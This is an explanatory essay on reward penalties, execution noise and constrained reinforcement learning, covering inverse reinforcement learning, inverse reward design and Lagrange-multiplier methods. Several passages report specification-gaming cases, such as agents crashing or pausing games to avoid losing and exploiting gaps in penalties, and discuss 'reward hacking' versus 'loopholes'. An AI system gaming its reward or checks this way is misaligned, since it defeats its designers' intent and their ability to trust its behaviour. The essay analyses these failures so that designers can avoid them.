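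Krakovna's list has better-documented cases. In a 2017 paper by Saunders and colleagues, an agent playing the video game Road Runner killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. In a 2008 paper by Salge and colleagues, an evolutionary method bred programs to play a strategy game and was more likely to delete those that lost. Several evolved ways to crash the game. The list doesn't link either case to execution noise. The cases show that agents get round penalties this way, but the claim that noise can lead them to do so rests on the calculation.

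In the robot example, a crash penalty above 20 would remove the incentive to crash at any noise level, because the step penalties total at most 20. But this fix works only because a failed attempt does nothing worse than run out of time.

### Doing nothing

Suppose instead that every failed attempt ends in a crash at the last step. Trying is now worth 30p − 20 − (1 − p)L, where L is the crash penalty. The robot can also stand still until time runs out, which loses 20 points.

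| L | Crash at once | Stand still | Try, p = 0.9 | Try, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | −20 | 6 | −18 |
| 30 | −30 | −20 | 4 | −32 |
| 100 | −100 | −20 | −3 | −81 |

The precise robot should try whether the penalty L is 10, 30 or 100. The noisy one should crash at once if L is 10 and stand still if L is 30 or 100. No penalty makes the noisy robot try, because trying beats standing still only if L is below 12.9 and beats crashing at once only if L is above 36.7. A designer who sees the crashes and raises the penalty will get a robot that stands still.

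Reducing the penalty per step helps a little. At 0.06 per step, the noisy robot should try if L is between 10 and 12.9. It is hard to set L within such a narrow range without knowing the noise precisely.

Standing still may also be the right policy, and it counts as getting round the penalty only if the designer would have preferred the robot to try. If a crash really is as bad as losing 30 points, a robot that crashes on 70 per cent of its attempts shouldn't try, and the designer should work on reducing the noise.

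The clearest case on the list is PlayFun, a game-playing program that Murphy described in 2013. It paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Pausing stops the clock as well as the falling blocks, so the program could not lose while the game was paused. An agent can also keep moving without making progress. In 2004, Vamplew reported on a Lego robot that earned reward for staying on a track. It learned to back up along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, so it never had to follow the curve ahead. The Hopper agents did something similar when they stood still to collect their reward for staying upright.

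A penalty for each step or for running out of time discourages inaction, but it also penalises waiting that the task requires. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars to cross junctions without traffic lights. They ended runs that took too long but didn't penalise them, since a car sometimes has to let others pass. To keep the cars moving, they gave progress along the route a fairly high weight. They warn that giving it the lowest weight risks a policy of never moving.

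### Staying just outside the boundary

An agent with less noise can pass closer to a penalty region. Suppose a car drives past a parked van. A collision subtracts 100 points, and every extra centimetre of clearance subtracts 0.01 because the car has to swing out further. If the steering error is normally distributed, the best clearance is the one where another centimetre reduces the expected collision penalty by exactly 0.01 points:

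d = σ √(2 ln[L / (kσ√(2π))])

Here L is 100 and k is the 0.01 points per centimetre.

| σ | Best clearance | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 35 cm | 1 in 3,700 passes |
| 5 cm | 18 cm | 1 in 7,800 passes |
| 1 cm | 4 cm | 1 in 43,000 passes |

Better steering makes collisions rarer but brings the car within 4 centimetres of the van on a typical pass. A designer who counts only collisions would see steady improvement. If the designer also wanted the car to keep a comfortable distance, the penalty region ends too close to the van, and a more precise car exploits that error more.

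Abouelazm and colleagues argue that most reward functions for driving have this fault, penalising the collision but not the risky actions that lead up to it. They describe a car blocked by an obstacle that never moves. A human driver would wait, but the car loses points for lack of progress, and after long enough these losses exceed the collision penalty. If waiting subtracts 1 point per second and a collision subtracts 100, the car scores higher by hitting the obstacle than by waiting longer than 100 seconds. Abouelazm and colleagues say adjusting the weights may reduce the problem but doesn't fully solve it.

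Even when only collisions are penalised, a risky approach lowers the agent's expected reward because it might end in a collision. This is why the car stays 35 centimetres from the van when its steering is poor. But an agent that is still learning has to discover this from rare collisions, whereas a penalty on the approach applies at every close pass. A near miss can also be bad in itself, for instance because it frightens a cyclist or forces another driver to brake. A penalty for collisions alone leaves out that harm, however well the agent learns.

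Their remedy is a penalty that rises as the car gets too close to something:

risk = [1 + ((|x| − c_x)/r_x)^a + ((|y| − c_y)/r_y)^b]^(−k)

The centres of the two vehicles are x apart lengthways and y apart sideways. The vehicles would touch at distances c_x and c_y, and r_x and r_y are the clearances the designer wants. The exponents a and b set which direction matters more, and k sets how far the penalty extends. The penalty is 1 at the point of contact and drops quickly towards zero beyond the desired clearance. One version uses fixed clearances, while another adapts them to the speed and acceleration of both vehicles. Better steering shrank the gap to the van, but it doesn't shrink these distances because the designer sets them directly.

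The new reward function reduced collisions by 21 per cent on average compared with earlier ones, and the cars also got further along their routes. The risk penalty may account for only part of the improvement, because the new function also put all objectives on a common scale, ranked them, and made the collision penalty depend on speed. The speed rule may also create a loophole. A collision at almost no speed is penalised half as much as one at full speed, which encourages braking before an unavoidable crash but also halves the penalty for slowly pushing an obstacle out of the way.

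Other boundaries are wrong because a sensor or a rule covers only part of what the designer cares about. The list includes a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, whose owner rewarded speed and penalised hits on its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back, though the only source for this is the owner's tweet. A better-documented example comes from a 2019 paper by Baker and colleagues, who trained agents to play hide-and-seek. When nothing penalised leaving the play area, some hiders learned to take a box and run away endlessly, though only in rare cases. The racing boat that OpenAI trained repeatedly hit other boats and caught fire, yet it still scored 20 per cent more than human players on average. Any points it lost by crashing were too few to prevent the crashes.

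### Training methods that shrink the penalty

A penalty can also lose its effect between the reward function and the learning algorithm. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in a method used to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. The robot had to move its gripper to a given position and angle under lunar gravity, without slipping, falling or overloading its joints.

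The method, called constraints as terminations, reduces the agent's reward whenever it violates a limit. Each step has a number δ between 0 and 1 that grows with the severity of the violation, and the agent maximises the expected value of

Σ γ^t · (1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁) … (1 − δ_t) · r_t

The product is the probability that the run would have survived to step t if each violation had ended it with probability δ. A violation therefore scales down the reward at that step and at every later one. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues capped δ at 0.25 for limits that the robot may exceed briefly, such as joint speed. δ is 1 for events that must never happen, such as a fall, so all further reward disappears.

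This works as intended if the rewards are positive. But designers usually discourage things like wasted power with a penalty, so that the reward is r⁺ − λψ, where r⁺ is the reward for the task, ψ is the power used and λ is its weight. After a violation, the agent receives

(1 − δ)r⁺ − (1 − δ)λψ

The violation scales down the power penalty along with the task reward. Suppose a step earns 1 point for the task and loses 3 for power, for a total of −2. If the robot also violates a limit with δ = 0.25, the total becomes −1.5. With the worst violation, δ = 1, it becomes 0. A joint that exceeds its limits on force and speed is also using a lot of power, so the penalty tends to be weakest when the robot is using the most power.

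Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues describe this as an incentive towards violation. Whether a violation raises the return depends on the sign of the total that it scales down, which includes all later rewards. If that total is positive, a violation still lowers the return, although the robot loses less for wasting power during the violation. If the total is negative, a violation raises the return, and the robot can in effect end the run early by committing one.

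The remedy is to make every part of the reward zero or positive. Instead of a penalty for using power, the robot receives a bonus for using little, proportional to exp(−ψ/μ). The bonus is largest when ψ is zero and shrinks towards zero as ψ grows, at a rate set by μ. Because no term is negative, scaling down their sum for a violation can never raise the return.

This doesn't restore the penalty's full effect. When δ is 1, the robot still gains nothing at that step by saving power. The bonus also levels off, losing 63 per cent of its maximum as ψ rises from 0 to μ but only about 1 per cent from 4μ to 5μ. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues set μ to half of the motors' normal peak power, which keeps ordinary movements out of the flat part. Positive rewards can also encourage an agent to prolong a run. In a task that ends at the goal, an agent could gain by never arriving. That does no harm here because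 the robot has a fixed 10 seconds and keeps earning reward for holding the right position.

The trained robot exceeded its soft limits for as little as a tenth of the time that a robot trained without them did, and it never broke a hard limit. The comparison, run entirely in simulation, tested the constraints as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using positive rewards.

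Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also point out that δ depends only on the worst violation at each step. A robot that is already slipping badly therefore gets no extra penalty for exceeding its joint speed limit, as long as the speed violation is less severe.

An arithmetic error can also cancel a penalty. In a 1998 study by Feldt, also on Krakovna's list, an evolutionary method designed a system for landing aircraft. The method produced designs that applied forces too large for the simulator's number format. The simulator recorded these forces as zero and gave the most violent landings a perfect score.

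Reward clipping weakens large penalties, although designers usually use it for another reason. A common method for training agents on Atari games raises every reward below −1 to −1 and lowers every reward above 1 to 1, so that one learning algorithm can handle games with very different scores. Applied to the delivery robot on the terrace, which loses 1 point per second and 100 for a fall, this would erase the fall penalty. A second with a fall in it would score −101 before clipping and −1 afterwards, the same as any other second, and it would still score −1 if the penalty were raised to a million.

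Some software for walking robots has an option that keeps only positive rewards, usually by replacing a negative total with zero at each step. The option is on by default in LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config*. An agent then has no reason to end a run early, since no step can score less than zero. But if a step earns 2 points for walking, a penalty of 5 and a penalty of 500 both reduce it to zero. The penalty for a fall can still work if the fall ends the run, because the agent loses its future rewards, but the amount it loses no longer depends on L. On the terrace, where every reward is negative, all routes would score zero.

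Dividing all rewards by the same constant is safer because it leaves the best policy unchanged. However, Irpan cites work by Henderson and colleagues showing that multiplying rewards by a constant can make a significant difference to how well an agent learns.

### Telling an exploit from a learning failure

Calling these behaviours exploits suggests that the agent has done something wrong. Knox and colleagues object that terms like "reward hacking" unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward function. They prefer the term "loopholes", which places the fault in the reward function. That term fits the robot that crashes on its first step, since no other policy has a higher expected return.

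Agents can also behave badly because they optimised poorly. Irpan thinks reward hacking is the exception, and that agents much more often get stuck in a poor solution because they explored too little or too much. His example is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward. One agent learned to run while lying on its back. Irpan guesses that it first found that falling forward was better than standing still, then that a backflip earned a little more, and that by then it was easier to learn to move upside down than to get up.

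To distinguish a loophole in the reward function from a learning failure, Knox and colleagues suggest changing a run just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two runs. If the original run scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole. If the corrected run scores higher, the agent has missed a better option, which suggests a learning failure. For example, if a HalfCheetah can run faster on its feet than on its back, running upright would earn more reward, so running upside down would be a learning failure.

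When actions are noisy, one corrected run isn't enough to tell whether the agent has failed to learn. In the first version of the robot example, where failed attempts run out of time, a corrected run scores 10 if it succeeds and −20 if it fails. At a 30 per cent chance of success, three in ten corrected runs would score higher than crashing at once and wrongly suggest that the agent had failed to learn. Corrected runs average −11, which is 1 point below the score for crashing, so detecting that difference reliably (at two standard errors) takes about 750 of them.

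The answer also depends on which policy controls the robot after the correction. If the robot succeeds only 30 per cent of the time because it has barely practised, continuing the corrected run with its present policy would make a learning failure look like a loophole. The corrected run should therefore use the best policy available under the actual noise. If the task is too large for an exact calculation, that policy can come from longer training or a hand-written controller.

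Some entries on the list are uncertain by this standard. In one, from 2019, a copy of the Go program AlphaGo learned to pass forever when passing was a legal move. When both players keep passing, the game ends and one normally loses, and that player could not have done worse by playing on. This looks more like a failure to learn than a flaw in the reward, but the list doesn't give the comparison of returns needed to confirm it.

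## Can a penalty be inferred from noisy behaviour?

An observer can often infer a penalty from an agent's behaviour if they know how noisy its actions are, but guessing the noise level can make the estimate wrong by a factor of hundreds.

Rearranging the aim-shift formula gives the penalty that explains an observed shift s:

1 + L = exp(2ws/σ²)

Suppose an agent aims 0.224 to the left of the centre of a target with w = 1. This aim is consistent with a σ of 0.5 and a penalty L of 5, or with a σ of 0.25 and a penalty of 1,295. Halving the assumed noise raises 1 + L to the fourth power, from 6 to 1,296, which multiplies the inferred penalty by 259. The table shows what an observer would infer when the true σ is 0.5.

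| Assumed σ | Inferred L (true L = 5) | Inferred L (true L = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,295 | 104 million |
| 0.45 | 8.1 | 297 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.55 | 3.4 | 44 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 2.2 |

An observer who sees many landing points can estimate σ from their scatter, but often the observer sees only which route an agent takes. The robot that loses 100 points for a fall can save 2 points by following an edge for ten steps. If it slips on 0.1 per cent of steps, the edge is its best route. An observer who thinks it slips on 1 per cent of steps would infer from this choice that the penalty is below 21, underestimating the penalty because they underestimated the robot's precision.

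### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to recover a reward function from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to Ng and Russell (2000), who wanted to model how people and animals learn and to obtain reward functions for artificial agents.

Any method that infers a penalty from behaviour needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how behaviour follows from rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists the three most common models. One assumes that the agent always acts optimally. Another, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best one. The third assumes that the agent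 maximises its return plus a bonus for randomness, as in entropy regularisation.

Even a correct model leaves some ambiguity. A robot that loses 100 points when it hits the floor, one step after leaving the edge, behaves exactly like one that loses 100γ points at the edge. Their behaviour differs only if someone hangs a net below the edge, which removes the first robot's reason to stay away but not the second's. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general theorem that no amount of data from one environment can rule out this kind of shift in when rewards arrive.

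A wrong assumption about noise does more damage. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. The transition function gives the probability of each result of each action, so it includes execution noise. They prove that if the observer's transition function differs at all from the one the agent acted under, none of the three models can guarantee an error below 0.5.

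A penalty cannot always be inferred from noisy behaviour, because an agent's choices depend only on the average reward of each action over its possible results. A step with a 1 per cent risk of losing 100 points has the same average reward as one with a 0.1 per cent risk of losing 1,000. An appendix to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* illustrates this with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 point for each of these moves, and another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the agent later moves on a grid without slips, the first function rewards going right and the second penalises it.

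This is a worst-case result that relies on reward functions that can assign any number to any transition. In the target example, where only L is unknown, a 10 per cent error in σ gives a penalty between 3.4 and 8.1 instead of 5, which is inaccurate but not arbitrary. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid the problem, provided the true one is still among them. Their longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reaches the same conclusion about transition functions. It also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a more accurate behavioural model reduced the error in the inferred reward.

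A wrong β does relatively little harm, because it multiplies every inferred reward by the same factor and leaves the ratio of penalty to reward unchanged. In theory, a wrong discount factor is as damaging as a wrong transition function. For example, if a penalty of 2,150 arrives after 50 steps and the agent discounts at 0.9, an observer who assumes 0.99 would infer a penalty of about 18.

### Slips that look like permission

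Some methods infer which states are forbidden instead of the size of a penalty. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes that the observer knows the task reward and tries to infer what else limits the agent. Suppose two routes are equally good and the agent takes the first one all ten times. The probability of this is 1 in 1,024 without a constraint, but 1 if the second route is forbidden. The method adds constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that makes the demonstrations most likely.

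Their model has no execution noise, so it treats every state the agent enters as one it chose to enter. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) explains that any set of constraints that a demonstration breaks has a likelihood of zero. If an agent carefully walks past a flower bed a thousand times and slips into it once, the model therefore treats the flower bed as allowed.

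Methods that infer a reward make a milder version of this mistake. Suppose an agent at an edge slips off on 2.5 per cent of its steps. An observer who treats each slip as a choice, and assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, would infer that stepping off is only 3.7 points worse than staying on, whatever the real penalty is.

In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) extended maximum likelihood constraint inference to noisy actions. They replaced each ban on a state with a limit on the probability of entering that state at the next step, and checked the limit against the action the agent chose rather than the state it reached. If the agent slips into a state after choosing an acceptably safe action, the observer therefore doesn't conclude that the state is allowed. The method requires the observer to know the chosen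 actions and the true slip rate.

The method was tested on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid with eight directions of movement. On 10 per cent of moves, the agent went in one of the seven other directions at random, so its chance of slipping into any particular neighbouring square was 1.4 per cent. If each demonstration passed next to a forbidden square once, the chance that at least one slipped into it would be 76 per cent, and one slip would be enough to mislead the earlier method.

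The new method's first five constraints were correct. The sixth was wrong because the remaining forbidden squares lay outside the area the agent had visited, and the method picked a square on the border of that area. The test was also fairly easy. The limit was 25 per cent for every square, which ruled out aiming at a forbidden square but allowed every other move beside it. The test didn't show whether the method can recover an agent's unknown tolerance for risk.

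An observer could instead discard the demonstrations that contain violations, but the remaining runs would make the agent look less noisy than it is. An observer who estimated the noise from those runs would then infer too large a penalty from the agent's aim. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) handles random environments but treats every state and action in the demonstrations as known to be safe, so it still needs demonstrations in which no slip caused a violation.

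### Caution that looks like a prohibition

The opposite mistake is to infer that an area is forbidden when the agent avoids it for another reason. Suppose the robot with the 2-point detour slips on 1 per cent of steps and loses 100 points for a fall. It always takes the detour because the edge path is too risky. An observer who knows only the rewards for speed would expect a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 to take the detour on 12 per cent of trips. The chance of ten detours in a row would then be about 1 in 1.7 billion, so an observer using constraint inference would wrongly conclude that the edge path is forbidden.

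McPherson and colleagues' rule for setting limits also tends to produce this mistake. For each state, it picks the lowest limit that the demonstrated actions satisfy, with a minimum that ensures the agent always has an allowed action. The rule therefore treats an agent that had no reason to take a risk as if it weren't allowed to take it.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove a related result for strict prohibitions. In their example, a driver crossing a forest avoids the trees and every other state outside the viability kernel, where a crash is already inevitable. The best policies are the same whether an expert avoids only the trees or this larger set, so demonstrations can't distinguish the two. Qadri and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, constraint inference recovers the larger set.

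The larger set depends on the car as well as the trees, and it grows with the disturbances the car has to withstand. Suppose gusts can push a light robot up to 30 centimetres towards a drop before it can correct its course, so it never goes closer than that. An observer who learns "keep 30 centimetres away" and applies it to a heavier robot that gusts move by only 5 centimetres will keep that robot off a safe path. Applying a 5-centimetre margin learned from the heavy robot to the light one could make it fall.

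For another robot with the same dynamics, the larger set is more useful than the location of the trees, because it marks where to start braking. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) learns collision limits for a quadcopter and a swimming robot.

### Treating a written penalty as evidence

A machine can also misread a penalty that its designer has written down, by taking the number literally in conditions the designer never considered. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

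P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the resulting behaviour in training)

Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The agent uses this formula to calculate the probability that each possible reward function is the true one.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the idea on a grid where a designer trained a robot on dirt and grass, and then lava appeared. An agent that took the written reward literally often drove across the lava. The inverse reward design agent inferred that any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the written reward was no evidence that lava was harmless. It then planned for the worst of a sample of plausible reward functions and mostly avoided the lava. It had more difficulty when the reward depended on a classifier that had not been trained on lava and sometimes mistook it for the target.

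These tests changed the terrain rather than the noise, but the same reasoning applies to the robot on the terrace. Suppose the designer tests it with a steering error of 10 centimetres, sets the fall penalty to 100, and sees it take the inner route. Any penalty above about 32 would have produced this behaviour. If the steering error then drops to 5 centimetres, a robot that takes the penalty of 100 literally will switch to the short route.

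With inverse reward design, the written penalty of 100 is evidence only that the true penalty is probably above 32. If β is 1 and half of the penalties the designer might have written lead to each route, a true penalty of 20 is about one-seventh as likely as one of 100, while 100 and 1,000 are almost equally likely. The short route is best only for penalties below 220, so a robot that plans for the worst plausible penalty stays on the inner route, which the designer saw it take in testing.

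This is the right result if the designer meant that the robot should never fall. But if 100 was the designer's actual estimate of how bad a fall is, the robot loses 2.7 points per trip by being too cautious. The method can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the behaviour that the penalty produced, not the penalty's value.

The result also depends on which penalties the robot initially considers possible. A robot that maximises its average return over the plausible penalties behaves as if the penalty were their mean. If it gives equal weight to every penalty from 32 to 300, the mean is 166 and it takes the short route. If the range extends to 1,000, the mean is 516 and it takes the inner route.

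Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the worst also makes an agent avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Their method requires solving a planning problem at every stage of the inference, and they tested it only with simple reward functions. It also assumes that designers' errors are random, whereas a designer who always underestimates noise makes the same error every time. The robot also needs the noise level the designer had in mind. If the designer had tested the robot at 5 centimetres and accepted the short route, but the robot assumed 10, it would infer that the designer approved of a route they never saw it take.

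### Measuring the noise, or changing it

The most direct way to resolve the ambiguity is to measure the noise separately, for example by having the agent aim at a target with no penalty nearby. With 100 attempts, the standard error of σ is about 7 per cent. In the target example, where the true penalty is 5, an error of that size would put the inferred penalty between 3.8 and 7.0.

An agent's aim depends on the noise it expects, which may differ from the noise it encounters. Suppose an agent learned to aim with a σ of 0.25 and a penalty of 5, and then moved to a machine with a σ of 0.5. An observer who measured the noise on the new machine perfectly would infer a penalty of 0.57 rather than 5. For a trained agent, the observer therefore needs the noise level from training. The same problem arises with people who misjudge how steady they are.

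If measuring the noise isn't possible, an observer can add a known amount. Doubling an unknown σ doesn't help, because the shift becomes four times as large whatever the penalty. But adding independent noise with a known standard deviation τ increases the shift by

τ² ln(1 + L) / (2w)

which doesn't depend on the original noise. With τ = 0.5, the agent with σ = 0.5 and L = 5 moves its aim from 0.224 to 0.45 left of centre. The agent with σ = 0.25 and L = 1,295 moves from the same starting point to 1.12. This works only if the agent has time to adjust to the added noise.

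Observing the agent at a second noise level can also show where a penalty starts. If the observer assumes the wrong boundary, assuming a larger penalty can compensate for the error at only one noise level. When the observer sees only choices between routes, each noise level gives a bound on the penalty. A robot that takes the detour when it slips on 0.2 per cent of steps and the edge route when it slips on 0.1 per cent must have a penalty between 101 and 201.

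Designers can provide similar evidence. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a separate reward function for each training environment, and an algorithm combines them to estimate the true one. A designer who approved the inner route at a steering error of 10 centimetres and the short route at 5 would narrow the estimated penalty for a fall to between 32 and 220.

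*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reports that several teams have proved that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different transition functions can resolve the ambiguity about the reward in inverse reinforcement learning. The paper's method chooses which environment to watch the expert in next, favouring those that reveal the most about what is still uncertain. In one test, Villin and colleagues learned rewards from 100 demonstrations and used those rewards to train policies for 1,000 new environments. The largest loss compared with the best policy was 0.18 when all the demonstrations came from one environment, 0.032 when they came from ten in rotation, and 0.029 when the method chose among the ten.

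In that test, most of the benefit came from having varied environments, and choosing among them added little. Choosing helped more when some of the ten environments were much more alike than others, with a largest loss of 0.13 compared with 0.20 for rotation. The environments had only 20 states, and the method assumes that the observer knows each one's transition function. Someone still has to measure the noise at each level, or at least know how much was added.

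## Do explicit constraints work better than penalties?

A designer who knows what rate of violations is acceptable can usually express it better as an explicit constraint than as a penalty. The constraint still sets the same limit when the noise or the rewards change, whereas the designer has to recalculate the penalty. But constraints are harder to train with and have several of the same faults.

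A constrained decision problem keeps two separate scores, a reward and a cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write the task as

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the budget. If a run with a fall costs 1 and any other run costs 0, a budget of 0.02 allows falls on 2 per cent of runs.

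In the earlier target example with w = 1, suppose the agent may land beyond the right edge on at most 1 per cent of attempts. It should then aim as close to the centre as this limit allows. The table shows that aim and the penalty that would lead to it.

| σ | Best aim under the constraint | Hits | Equivalent penalty L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | Over 99.9% | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.16 | 94% | 2.7 |
| 1 | −1.33 | 36% | 13.2 |

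Suppose the designer chooses a penalty of 2.7 when σ = 0.5, and σ later rises to 1. Even after retraining under the new noise, the agent will land beyond the edge on 4.9 per cent of attempts. An agent retrained under the constraint will still do so on 1 per cent of attempts.

### Three kinds of limit

A constraint can limit the expected cost, the probability of a high cost, or the average cost of the worst runs. Suppose a delivery robot can take a route with a kerb that it often scrapes or one with a small drop where it occasionally falls.

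| | Kerb route | Drop route |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 10 on 10% of trips | 30 on 3% of trips |
| Expected damage | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Chance of damage above 5 | 10% | 3% |
| Average damage on the worst 5% of trips | 10 | 18 |

The drop route has the lower expected damage. It also does better under a chance constraint, which limits the probability that damage exceeds a threshold, here 5. But the kerb route is better by conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average damage in the worst 5 per cent of runs. If each fall did 50 points of damage instead of 30, the kerb route would have the lower expected damage too. The drop route would still do better under the chance constraint, because the constraint depends only on how often damage exceeds the threshold, not by how much.

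Papers don't all use the name CVaR for the same quantity. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the expected excess over a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 5, the expected excess is 0.5 for the kerb route and 0.75 for the drop route.

Most methods limit only the expected cost, so individual runs can still be very bad. *Saute RL* (2022) compared several methods on a simulated car driving to a goal. One method that adjusts its penalty automatically had an average cost of about 17 during training, but a tenth of its runs had a cost of 51 or more. The paper's own method, which adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes, had an average cost of 0.22 and a slightly lower task score (2.81 compared with 2.91).

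### A case that no penalty per violation can reproduce

Suppose policy A earns 10 points per trip and commits a violation on 5 per cent of trips, while policy B earns 8 and never commits one. The designer allows violations on at most 2 per cent of trips.

With a penalty of L per violation, A has an expected return of 10 − 0.05L. Any L below 40 therefore makes A the best policy, with more than twice the allowed violations, and any L above 40 makes B the best, with none of the budget used. The best solution within the budget is to use A on 40 per cent of trips, chosen at random. This gives violations on exactly 2 per cent of trips and earns

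0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8

At L = 40, this mixture scores 8.8 − 0.02 × 40 = 8, but A, B and every other mixture of the two also score 8, so the agent has no reason to choose the right one.

A penalty on the overall violation rate can work better. Wolf and colleagues used a squared penalty that applies only to the excess over the budget. With a coefficient of 20,000, the best mixture would use A on 42 per cent of trips and result in violations on 2.1 per cent, which is close to the constrained solution.

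*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with several requirements and no noise. An agent moves between three places. From place 0 it has to go to place 1 or 2, and from either of those it can stay or return to place 0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of places 1 and 2, and otherwise as much time as possible in place 0. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

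The designer could instead replace the requirements with rewards, giving 1 point for each step in place 0 and λ₁ and λ₂ points for each step in the other two places. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the agent spends half its time in place 0, which leaves too little time for the other two. If either is above 1, the agent stays in the place with the highest reward and stops visiting place 0. The correct policy earns the most reward only when both equal 1, and then every other policy earns the same amount.

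### How a multiplier adjusts the penalty

The most common way to train under a constraint is to let the penalty change during training. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times its cost, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the algorithm updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost is over budget and falls while it is under. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation".

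In the A/B example, suppose η is 100 and λ starts at zero. The agent first learns A, so λ rises by 3 per round and passes 40 after 14 rounds. If the agent switched to B immediately, λ would fall by 2 per round until A became the better policy again, and the agent would keep alternating between them. But a real agent takes time to learn a new policy. If the switch takes another 20 rounds, λ reaches 102 and then needs more than 30 rounds of B to fall back below 40.

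This lag causes the oscillation. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising while the cost is over budget and peaks just as the cost comes back within it. The large penalty then makes the agent too cautious. Stooke and colleagues observed this pattern in their training runs and point out that engineers know it from badly tuned controllers that respond only to accumulated error.

Stooke and colleagues address this with PID control, a standard engineering method that adds two terms to the update. One responds to the current excess and the other to how quickly the cost is changing, so the penalty adjusts before a large total excess has built up. This reduced both the oscillations and the violations in their experiments.

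Later papers found PID control hard to tune. When *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), which proposes an alternative, lowered the weight on the rate of change from 1 to 0.001 in a simulated driving task, the violation rate rose from 51 to 99.8 per cent. *LOCU* (2026) tested tasks with several constraints and found that only a narrow range of settings kept costs fairly steady near their limits. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that using a neural network to set a different multiplier for each state makes the oscillation worse, partly because the network can penalise safe areas near hazards.

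Choosing the best multiplier at each round, instead of adjusting it gradually, doesn't solve the problem. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, for a fixed policy, the best multiplier is zero if the policy is within budget and as large as the algorithm allows if it isn't.

Belouadah and colleagues instead add a temporary correction whenever the cost exceeds its limit, scaled to how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy. They compared this method with others on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. The new method stayed within the limit in all nine, while the ordinary multiplier method and the PID version each finished over it in four. The ordinary method was over by less than 1 point in two of its four. The PID version also earned much less reward in the navigation tasks (6.2 compared with 27.7 in one of them).

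### Keeping track of the budget during use

Even a well-behaved multiplier can't make an agent settle on the right policy in the A/B example, so a designer who stops training gets whichever policy the agent has at the time. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to update the multipliers after training.

The method adds the multipliers to the state, so the agent observes them along with its surroundings, and trains one policy to act well for any values they might take. During use, each multiplier rises when the agent falls behind on its requirement and falls when the agent gets ahead. In the three-place example, too little time in place 1 raises λ₁ until the agent goes there and stays a while. The agent's average behavior over time solves the task, although none of the policies it switches between does so alone. The agent provably meets every requirement in the long run and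 earns close to the best possible reward, with a gap that shrinks as the step size decreases.

In a larger simulation, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues had an agent monitor four regions for at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

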